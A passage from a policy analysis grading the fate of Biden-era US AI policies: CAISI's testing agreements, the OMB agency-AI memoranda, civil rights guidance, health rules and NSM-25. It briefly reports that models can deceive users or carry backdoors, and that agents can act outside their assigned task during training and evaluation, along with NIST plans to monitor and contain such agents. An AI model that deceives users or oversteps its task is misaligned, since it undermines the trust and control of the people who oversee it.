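Customer checks came back through export control law instead. In January 2026, when BIS relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China, it required Chinese buyers to screen their own users for unauthorised remote access. In November it extended such checks to foreign data centres generally. Like the 2024 proposal, the November rule makes suppliers find out who is renting the chips. The 2024 proposal would have applied to American cloud providers and all their foreign customers, without stopping anyone from renting. The November checks fall on exporters and foreign data centres, cover only customers linked to embargoed countries, and can lead to a refusal.

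The November rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States. McGuire calls this a "huge loophole" and predicts that Chinese companies will move their rented computing from Malaysia to northern Virginia. For data centres in the United States, the unfinished proposal would have required cloud companies to identify their customers and report any large training run, though it would not have blocked Chinese customers.

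## What happened to the AI Safety Institute and its testing?

The US AI Safety Institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. It had no power over developers comparable to the Bureau of Industry and Security's power to refuse chip exporters a licence, and in January 2025 no statute required the government to keep it open. The Trump administration kept the institute but rewrote its mission and renamed it twice. By late 2026 it had testing agreements with more companies than under Biden, but it had no permanent director and had reportedly stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed.

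### The institute in January 2025

The institute was a small office inside NIST. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, its initial budget was $10 million, and the consortium that supported its work had more than 280 members, including the main AI developers.

The institute's most useful asset was early access to models. Under August 2024 agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic were to give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. Testing before release can find a dangerous ability while the developer still has time to add safeguards. The institute and its British counterpart used this access to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the two governments' first joint evaluation.

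The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests and did not include the other frontier developers.

### Five months of uncertainty

When Trump revoked Order 14110, he removed Biden's instructions to the institute but did not close it. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, counted the institute among the Biden initiatives that Trump had maintained. They thought the most notable change so far was in language, because the new officials avoided the word "safety". They cited Vice President JD Vance's statement that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

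The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, according to the certification company AI CERTs. That month, the institute took no part in the AI summit in Paris, but it announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models.

In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute would be renamed within days. According to a source who had seen an early draft of the press release, the office would keep largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name that omitted "Safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

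Lutnick's remarks suggest that he objected more to regulation than to testing. At an awards ceremony on 27 May, he said that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and added, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The official announcement was harsher, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. That complaint poorly describes the institute, which had no regulatory power and mainly did the voluntary testing that Lutnick wanted to continue.

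### The old mission and the new one

Lutnick kept the office inside NIST and made it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, according to the agency's slides (NIST (2025)). The table compares the functions listed in the announcement, as reproduced by the innovation policy organisation SSTI, with the tasks that the institute's leaders and the White House set out under Biden.

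| Function | Institute under Biden | CAISI from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Advance the science of AI safety | Joint research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI | Safety aim dropped |
| Guidance | Draft advice to developers on preventing misuse | Guidelines on the security of AI systems; help with voluntary standards | Kept, with a focus on security |
| Company agreements | Voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators | Kept |
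| Risks to test for | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models acting maliciously on their own or automating the building of other models; bias and free expression "as appropriate" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical threats | Narrowed |
| Foreign models | No stated task | Compare American and adversary systems; look for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Work with other agencies | Taskforce with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Kept, with more security agencies |
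| Work abroad | Network of national safety institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation; ensure American dominance of standards | New purpose |

The words "such as" leave CAISI free to test for risks that are not on the shorter list, but loss of control is no longer a stated concern for American models. Lutnick told CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, where he treated it as a threat from a foreign government. But a model from any country can also deceive its users because of how its developer trained it.

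Lutnick mostly kept functions that Biden officials had already defended on national security grounds, which is some evidence that the institute survived because of its security work. Its main purpose had been safety, and its new managers kept the office but removed safety from its mission. However, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributes its survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. The office also cost little, and companies could refuse its tests. Any of these could have been enough to save it.

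The second renaming resulted from a September 2026 order in which Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, except where a statute uses the older term. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order gives the new term the same meaning that the law already gives to artificial intelligence. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same functions as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and small changes to the names of NIST's internal units.

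### What CAISI has tested and published

By early June 2026, CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and security research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the earlier partners had renegotiated their agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. The new agreements raised the number of frontier developers working with CAISI from two to five, which removed much of the second limit the Congressional Research Service had identified.

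NIST has featured two assessments of individual models from 2026, both of Chinese systems. In April CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Both models are open-weight, so CAISI could download them without an agreement and had no developers' trade secrets to protect. This makes it easier to publish results about Chinese models than about unreleased American ones. The public therefore learns more about the risks of foreign systems than about those of the American models that far more Americans use.

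CAISI's best documented test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with Scale AI. Scale AI released it in October 2026 as the first benchmark from the partnership announced in February 2025. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas experts wrote DualChem's questions to be ambiguous, so that the same procedure could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. The developers kept the questions private because a model that had seen them in training could score well without having the ability being tested.

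FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the results for about 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

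These figures come from Scale and measure what a model knows about chemistry, not how much it could help a novice. Researchers call that help "uplift" and usually measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. On 24 November NIST published a draft guide to such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February.

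NIST has also issued AI 800-3, which argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to interpret their results, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after release. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI during procurement. It is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate a system without exposing confidential data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. Such methods could make companies more willing to allow tests.

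CAISI has continued to work with the British institute, and both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Like CAISI, the network has continued its work since "safety" was removed from its name, publishing key practices and open questions on measurement.

### Directors, money and the White House

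CAISI's management has been much less stable than its mission. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

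CAISI still gets $10 million a year, the same as its initial budget, though it now has agreements with five frontier developers and must also assess foreign models. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Developers have reasons to want a competent government tester, since a favourable result from one is more credible than their own assurances.

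In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. CAISI seems to have stopped publishing findings about particular models, which are the results the public would most want to see. The Associated Press's statement that the office has stopped publishing its research is too broad, because CAISI published DualChem in October and the draft on uplift in November.

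Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. CAISI formally remains part of NIST, and nobody has shown that an official changed a finding, though outsiders would find it hard to detect interference in reports that are no longer public.

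CAISI also has a limited part in the government's newest program for testing frontier models. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, Trump gave the National Security Agency the leading role in deciding which models are covered, and NIST is one of several agencies to be consulted.

### Was it only a change of label?

The case for continuity is that the office has the same parent agency, still tests models by agreement before release, and finished a project it announced in the first weeks of Trump's term. MacKenzie wrote in June 2025 that the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name, and the 2026 company agreements support this.

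Some work on loss of control has continued, although the mission text doesn't mention it. In November 2026, NIST set out plans for responding to AI incidents, based on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes planned guidance on highly capable agents that do things outside their assigned task during training and evaluation. NIST also plans a consortium group on monitoring and containing such agents. Both plans cover what a Biden official would have called AI safety. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that NIST has been developing voluntary incident guidance with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency.

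The critics are more concerned with who controls the results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar shift in focus across the government, from making AI systems behave in line with human values to protecting them and the country from attack.

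The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets binding standards. The AI Safety Institute, by contrast, never set binding standards, and its agreements never required test results to be published, so critics who compare CAISI with a regulator are asking for more than Biden created. Their complaint about publication is stronger, because a secret test can still lead a developer to fix a model, but buyers and lawmakers can't act on results they don't see.

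Private evaluators could fill part of the gap. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent testing firms, but both companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asks what role is left for government testing if companies are also told to hire their own evaluators. One possible answer is that CAISI can work with classified weapons information and share methods with intelligence agencies, though its mission covers only unclassified evaluations.

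Testing is also becoming technically harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act, even for simple tasks such as booking a flight. An agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, so evaluators have to examine every step. This takes more staff time than marking answers, and CAISI has a small, fixed budget.

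The institute's grade is "altered" for both December 2025 and December 2026. More than its name changed, because Lutnick dropped the safety aim, added foreign models to its work and gave its international work a different purpose. "Hollowed out" overstates the loss, at least for testing, since that main function survived and reached more companies. The 2026 grade is less secure than the 2025 one because few people outside the government and the companies would know if CAISI had largely stopped testing American models. In that case, the correct grade might be "lapsed".

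### The risk framework and the misuse guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary advice on finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The White House recommended in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST's slides for a January 2026 workshop still listed the framework among the agency's current work and described it as a way to manage risks "to individuals, organizations, and society" (NIST (2026)).

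The request matters more for the framework's generative AI profile of July 2024 than for the framework itself. In the profile, NIST listed harmful bias, environmental impacts and threats to reliable information among the main risks of generative models, so removing those subjects would take out whole parts of it. The framework could lose a few phrases and work much as before.

The framework and profile are graded "kept" for December 2025 and, provisionally, for December 2026. A revision that follows the Action Plan would change the second grade to "altered". Both grades count as survival, but the difference matters for the rights explanation, because the White House asked NIST to cut the passages on fairness but not the advice on reliability.

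AI 800-1, the guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models, was in its second draft when Biden left office. Its provisional grade is "lapsed" for both dates, assuming NIST has not issued a final version. A final text with much the same advice would make it "kept". NIST's newer publications partly overlap with it. For example, the November 2026 draft on uplift covers how to measure whether a model helps people do something they could not do before, which a developer needs to know to judge the risk of misuse. But that draft is a guide for evaluators, while AI 800-1 advised developers on managing the risk, so the draft does not count as a remade version.

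### The company commitments of 2023

In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models before release and protect the weights. The Associated Press reports that the companies agreed to share details with the institute and to follow official guidelines for tests and transparency reports. The institute did not exist until that November, so that account must partly describe the companies' later dealings with the government.

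No formal act ended the commitments, and companies could go on keeping them by choice. But Trump did not build on them when he wanted promises of his own. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces its four points:

- Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
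- An internal team will check that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will check them as well.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord, and both rely on internal and external testing for dangerous capabilities. The accord is more specific about who inside a company is responsible. It is weaker on disclosure, because reports go to the board and none of its four points requires a company to share test results with the government or the public. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. A generally supportive RedState writer who spent 30 years in regulated industries noted that the accord contains no standards for an auditor to apply.

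The 2023 commitments are graded "lapsed" for December 2025 because Trump's officials do not appear to have held the companies to them. The grade for December 2026 is "lapsed, remade", though "remade" would not apply if the commitments' main purpose was to inform the public.

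## What happened to the rights protections?

The six measures aimed mainly at protecting rights had mixed outcomes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rewrote its two memoranda on federal agencies' use of AI but kept most of their duties. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights disappeared from the White House website, and agencies dropped most of their guidance on AI in hiring, housing and credit. Both health rules survived 2025, though one faced a proposal for repeal.

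### OMB's rules for agencies

In M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young, required agencies to meet minimum standards by 1 December 2024 for any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline Trump had set, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (AGORA, 2025), which has the same basic design. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, for which Biden set separate limits in NSM-25.

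The White House claimed in a fact sheet, summarised in the Benton Institute's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, that the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found the guidance similar to Biden's. Most of the administrative duties did continue, but the White House's description fits the protections against unequal treatment.

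| Duty | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Every agency; at least grade 15 in smaller ones | Every agency; at least grade 14 in smaller ones | Kept |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Yearly, including risks of inequitable outcomes | Yearly | Kept, without the equity detail |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data and risks; no use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; an official signs to accept the risk | Altered |
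| Testing before use | In real-world conditions | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes | Kept |
| Independent review | Required | Required | Kept |
| Monitoring | Human review at least once a year | "Periodic" human review | Loosened |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required | Kept |
| Human review on appeal | Where practicable, for uses affecting rights | When appropriate, for all high-impact uses | Kept, for more uses |
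| Notice to people after an adverse decision | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Opt-out in favour of a human | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible | Mostly dropped |
| Equity checks | Look for disparities between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | Describe data on protected groups; plan against unlawful discrimination | Mostly dropped |
| Consultation | Ask affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate | Weakened |

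Much of the continuity comes from the statutes behind M-24-10. In M-25-21, OMB describes safeguards for privacy and civil rights as consistent with the AI in Government Act. According to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, the inventories began with an order that Trump signed at the end of his first term, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022. Trump's officials therefore could not abolish them on their own.

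M-25-21 made it easier for agencies to exempt their own tools. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a use on OMB's list of risky purposes was not risky. The decision required a documented risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees it only on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each such decision. M-25-21 also exempts small, short pilots that the chief AI officer has certified, even when they involve members of the public.

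### One risk category instead of two

M-24-10 defined two categories of risky AI use. A use was "rights-impacting" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person's civil rights, opportunities or access to government services. It was "safety-impacting" if the output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Nine minimum practices applied to both categories, and six more applied only to rights-impacting uses.

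In M-25-21, OMB merged the safety-impacting and rights-impacting categories into one, "high-impact" AI, with a single list of seven practices. Most of its cuts were to the six extra practices for rights-impacting AI. The appeals requirement survived and now covers safety decisions too. OMB reduced consultation to an option to send feedback, and it folded the special monitoring for discrimination into a general check for breaches of privacy and civil rights law. The memo has no real replacement for the other three practices, which covered equity, notice and opting out.

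The merger also narrowed the presumption that certain uses are risky. M-24-10 applied it if AI controlled or "significantly influenced" the outcome of a listed activity, whereas M-25-21 applies it only if AI is a principal basis for the decision. The lists shrank from 28 entries, one of them on both lists, to 15. The purposes removed include detecting emotions, monitoring students online and recommending child custody. Some of these uses may still meet the general definition, which covers access to education, for example, but an agency must now decide that without a presumption.

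Hiring shows how much room "principal basis" leaves for interpretation. Screening applicants for federal jobs is still on the list of presumed high-impact uses. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the stricter category. The agency's reading is defensible if officials weigh each application themselves, but applicants lose the protections in practice if officials mostly accept the software's ranking.

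### A benefits tool under both memoranda

Suppose an agency uses software to recommend approving or denying disability benefit claims, and a caseworker signs each decision. The software wrongly recommends denial for 4% of eligible applicants under 50 and 9% of those over 50.

Under M-24-10, OMB would have presumed the tool rights-impacting because it significantly influences eligibility for a government benefit. The agency would have had to test the tool in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team review it, and compare its accuracy across demographic groups, which should have shown the gap between 4% and 9%. The agency would have had to reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have had to stop using the tool for decisions. It would also have had to tell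 any applicant rejected with the tool's help that AI was involved and how to contact the agency and appeal. Applicants could have asked for a human decision from the start, unless the chief AI officer had waived that option.

M-25-21 still lists deciding eligibility for benefits, and a caseworker's signature alone does not take the tool off the list. But the agency could conclude that the decision really rests on the caseworker's own reading of the file. An official would record that conclusion, and the seven practices would not apply.

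If the agency did classify the tool as high-impact, it would still have to test the tool, assess its effects on civil rights, obtain an independent review and offer an appeal. But it would not have to compare error rates by age, so it might never find the gap. M-25-21 leaves in place other laws that may require a letter explaining a denial, but it does not require the letter to mention AI. An appeal is less useful to someone who does not know that software contributed to the mistake.

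### Buying AI

*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), issued as memorandum M-24-18, extended the same protections to contractors. It gave agencies until 1 November 2024 to identify their contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, and until 1 December to make those contracts comply. It also set extra practices for generative AI and for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits.

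Its replacement is M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by Trump's budget director, Russell Vought (2025). It requires contracts to ensure compliance with the high-impact practices. Agencies must be able to test products regularly, and their independent evaluations must use their own data, which vendors should not be able to see. Vendors may not use non-public government data to train commercial models without consent. It also directs agencies to favour American AI and avoid dependence on a single supplier.

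The replacement initially covers fewer contracts because it applies only to those from solicitations issued 180 days or more after April 2025, and to renewals after that date. Older contracts can continue unchanged until renewal. M-25-21 still governs how agencies use products bought under those contracts, but an agency may struggle to test a tool if the contract does not require the vendor to cooperate. For generative AI and biometrics, Vought promised "playbooks" in place of the old requirements.

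### Whether agencies met the 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses or stop those uses. The previous deadline was in December 2024, so agencies that had missed it got another 16 months.

The number of tools grew quickly in the meantime. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) reports 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, up 69% from 2,133 a year earlier. Part of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 largely because it began to count research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventories leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

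For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Some had complied, others had reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline altogether. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has by far the most high-impact uses, filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed tools and moved four others back to development or retired them, which is good evidence that the rule still had force. Other agencies' claims are harder to believe. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed monitoring as still in development and the independent review as incomplete. The General Services Administration said it had not had to end any use, but outsiders cannot check this because it does not sort its uses by risk.

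Homeland Security updated its inventory only in July. It has more than 50 high-impact uses, and its tools can affect whether people enter or stay in the country. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and had erased the risk information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said the agency had "deleted the evidence" of its earlier work. The department also downgraded a database that officers search when they screen visa applications, explaining that its results are not a principal basis for any decision.

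Agencies also classify their tools differently. The Labor Department listed only one high-impact use, software that removes personal information from documents. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency needed better classification and an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had given large agencies until July 2025 to convene such a board.

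Both memoranda let a chief AI officer waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver or state that they have none, but OMB does not appear to have published a government-wide total, so the number of waivers is unclear. The reporting on the deadline suggests that agencies more often escaped the duties by reclassifying or retiring a tool. Reclassification matters more than waivers because downgrading a tool removes all seven practices, not just particular ones for a stated reason.

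The administration defended the rewrite on grounds of speed and cost. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in the White House announcement (2025) that agencies had fallen behind "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The Federation of American Scientists offers some independent support for this, having found that AI guidance layered on top of ordinary procurement rules could be hard for agencies and vendors to navigate. That finding supports simpler procedures, but it does not explain why OMB dropped notice to individuals, which costs little when an agency is already sending a decision letter. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that without the safeguards "some of the riskiest tools used by federal agencies are left without real oversight".

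Both memoranda are graded "altered" for December 2025 and December 2026. Most of the duties continued, but the cuts removed much of what had made the memoranda rights measures.

### The order against disparate-impact enforcement

On 23 April 2025, three weeks after OMB replaced the memoranda, Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability, the rule that a practice can be illegal if it falls much more heavily on one group and is not justified by a legitimate need, even if nobody intended to discriminate. He told agencies to give low priority to enforcing such rules and the attorney general to start repealing some of them, and he ordered reviews of pending cases.

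The order weakens disparate impact, the legal theory most useful against biased software, though he did not mention AI as a target. A hiring program has no intentions, and its buyer may know nothing about how it ranks people. If it passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women with similar qualifications, the women's pass rate is half the men's, well below the four-fifths ratio that federal agencies have long used as a warning sign. A challenger relying on disparate impact can start from those numbers instead of having to prove intent, which they will usually have no evidence of.

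The administration argues that this liability pushes employers to balance their workforce by race or sex to avoid lawsuits, and that this is itself unequal treatment. Civil rights groups reply that the law allows any practice an employer can justify as necessary for the job, and that bias would otherwise go unpunished when intent can't be proved. The administration's concern has some force when an employer adjusts scores by group just to make the totals match. It has much less force when a test for disparities shows that the software is measuring the wrong thing, as it would be if the benefits tool misread older applicants' medical records.

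The order did not change any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue under it, but they have lost most of the federal government's help. The order also affects M-25-21, which requires agencies to guard against "unlawful discrimination". An agency that follows the administration's narrower view of what is unlawful could find the gap in the benefits tool and decide it need not act.

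### The Blueprint and the civil rights guidance

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. It was removed from the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025, and the National Archives keeps a copy with Biden's other web pages. Trump did not formally revoke it, so its grade is "lapsed" for both dates.

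The Blueprint was not binding, but Young recommended it to agencies in M-24-10, which turned its principles on notice and human alternatives into requirements. The main text of M-25-21 does not mention the Blueprint.

Four agencies had issued guidance that applied existing civil rights, labour and consumer law to AI, and each treated it differently:

- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination law at work, took down its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. One document, from 2022, dealt with disability, and another, from 2023, with disparate impact.
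- The Labor Department left its best-practice guide for employers available for a time, with a warning that it might not reflect current policy.
- The Department of Housing and Urban Development withdrew its 2024 guidance on tenant screening and online housing advertisements later in 2025.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, including those on how lenders must explain a refusal of credit when an algorithm made the decision.

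The underlying legal duties remain. A lender must still give an applicant specific reasons for refusing credit, and a landlord who screens tenants with software is still subject to the Fair Housing Act. But the guidance had explained how officials would apply existing laws to new tools, and its withdrawal left companies with more freedom and less certainty. The Bureau's general justification was that guidance should not impose burdens that the law does not. Consumer and civil rights groups answered that the documents mostly explained existing duties.

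The grade for this group is "rescinded" for both dates. "Lapsed" would also be defensible, because only the housing and consumer agencies clearly ended their guidance by a formal act.

### The two health rules

Both binding rules came from the Department of Health and Human Services. The first, from May 2024, implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. Hospitals, insurers and doctors must make reasonable efforts to identify any patient care tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar factors as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. For example, a hospital might find that a formula for estimating kidney function adjusts for race, which can delay a patient's transplant referral.

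This duty applied from 1 May 2025, more than three months into Trump's term. Courts have struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but not its section on clinical tools, which the department does not appear to have repealed. The duty is graded "kept" for both dates. The second grade is provisional because the disparate-impact order makes vigorous enforcement unlikely, and the grade should be "lapsed" if the department has stopped enforcing the duty altogether.

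The second rule, published in January 2024, covers developers of health record software that want federal certification. Since January 2025 they have had to show clinicians 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as what data it was trained on and how it was tested for validity and fairness. Before relying on a sepsis prediction tool for a child, for instance, a doctor can see whether it was developed only on adults.

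In December 2025 the department proposed to remove this requirement as part of a plan to cut more than half of its certification criteria. It argued that the disclosures burdened developers and that clinicians made little use of them. But hospitals also need the information to choose and check software, even if busy doctors rarely use it, and developers have little reason to volunteer their products' weaknesses. The comment period closed in February 2026.

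The transparency rule is graded "kept" for December 2025, when its repeal was only a proposal. It is provisionally graded "kept" for December 2026 as well, which assumes the department has not finalized the repeal. If it has, the 2026 grade becomes "rescinded".

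## What happened to Biden's memorandum on AI in national security?

Biden signed NSM-25, his memorandum on AI in national security, on 24 October 2024. It stayed in force under Trump until he replaced it with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Both presidents wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly and American AI companies to be protected from foreign spies. But NSPM-11 left out the detailed limits that Biden had set on how those agencies could use AI.

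### What Biden ordered

NSM-25 was nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Much of it was meant to get agencies to use AI. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to form a working group on simplifying purchasing, so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. Biden also made it a national security priority to let foreign AI specialists enter and work in the United States.

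To protect AI companies from spying, Biden gave intelligence officials 180 days to identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could most plausibly disrupt or compromise. The committee that vets foreign investment in American companies was to consider whether a deal would give the buyer access to training techniques or model weights.

Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers who agreed to let it test their models. The institute would lead unclassified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified information to test whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers. Agencies had to send the institute their results within 30 days, and the institute had to report to the president at least once a year.

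The limits on use were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered AI in national security systems and had nine bans, under which agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights
- unlawfully restrict free speech or access to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex, religion or similar traits
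- infer emotions from personal data, except for a lawful and justified reason
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based only on AI output without a clear warning
- remove human involvement from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons

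Some of these bans added little, since agencies were already forbidden to "unlawfully" disadvantage anyone. The bans concerning immigration decisions and nuclear weapons were more specific.

Other uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, were allowed but presumed "high impact". Agencies had to follow 12 practices for high-impact uses, including realistic testing, training for operators and a check for differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A chief AI officer could waive a practice for up to a year at a time but could not waive the bans. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the policy as a strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI", according to Stars and Stripes (2024).

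### Nineteen months in force

Trump's revocation list of 20 January 2025 did not include NSM-25. He instead ordered a review, which was due by 6 March. The White House does not appear to have published any recommendation from the review, so it is unclear whether officials decided to keep NSM-25 or never reached a decision.

The Trump administration revoked or replaced documents that NSM-25 relied on. NSM-25 took its definitions from Order 14110, and the framework was the national security counterpart of M-24-10, which OMB replaced in April 2025. The framework allowed for successors to M-24-10, so it could still operate.

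Agencies had to start following the 12 practices by 22 April 2025, three months into Trump's term, but there is little public evidence of whether they did. NSM-25 is graded "kept" as of December 2025 because its text was still in force and unchanged. If agencies had stopped carrying it out, "lapsed" would be more accurate.

### How the two memoranda compare

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four pillars: adopting AI, adapting commercial tools, assuring that systems work and stay under control, and holding commanders accountable. The table compares only the public texts. NSM-25 had a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11, so either annex could contain further limits.

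| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Act with "responsible speed"; simplify purchasing | Provide the most advanced models "without delay", from several vendors | Kept, with more urgency |
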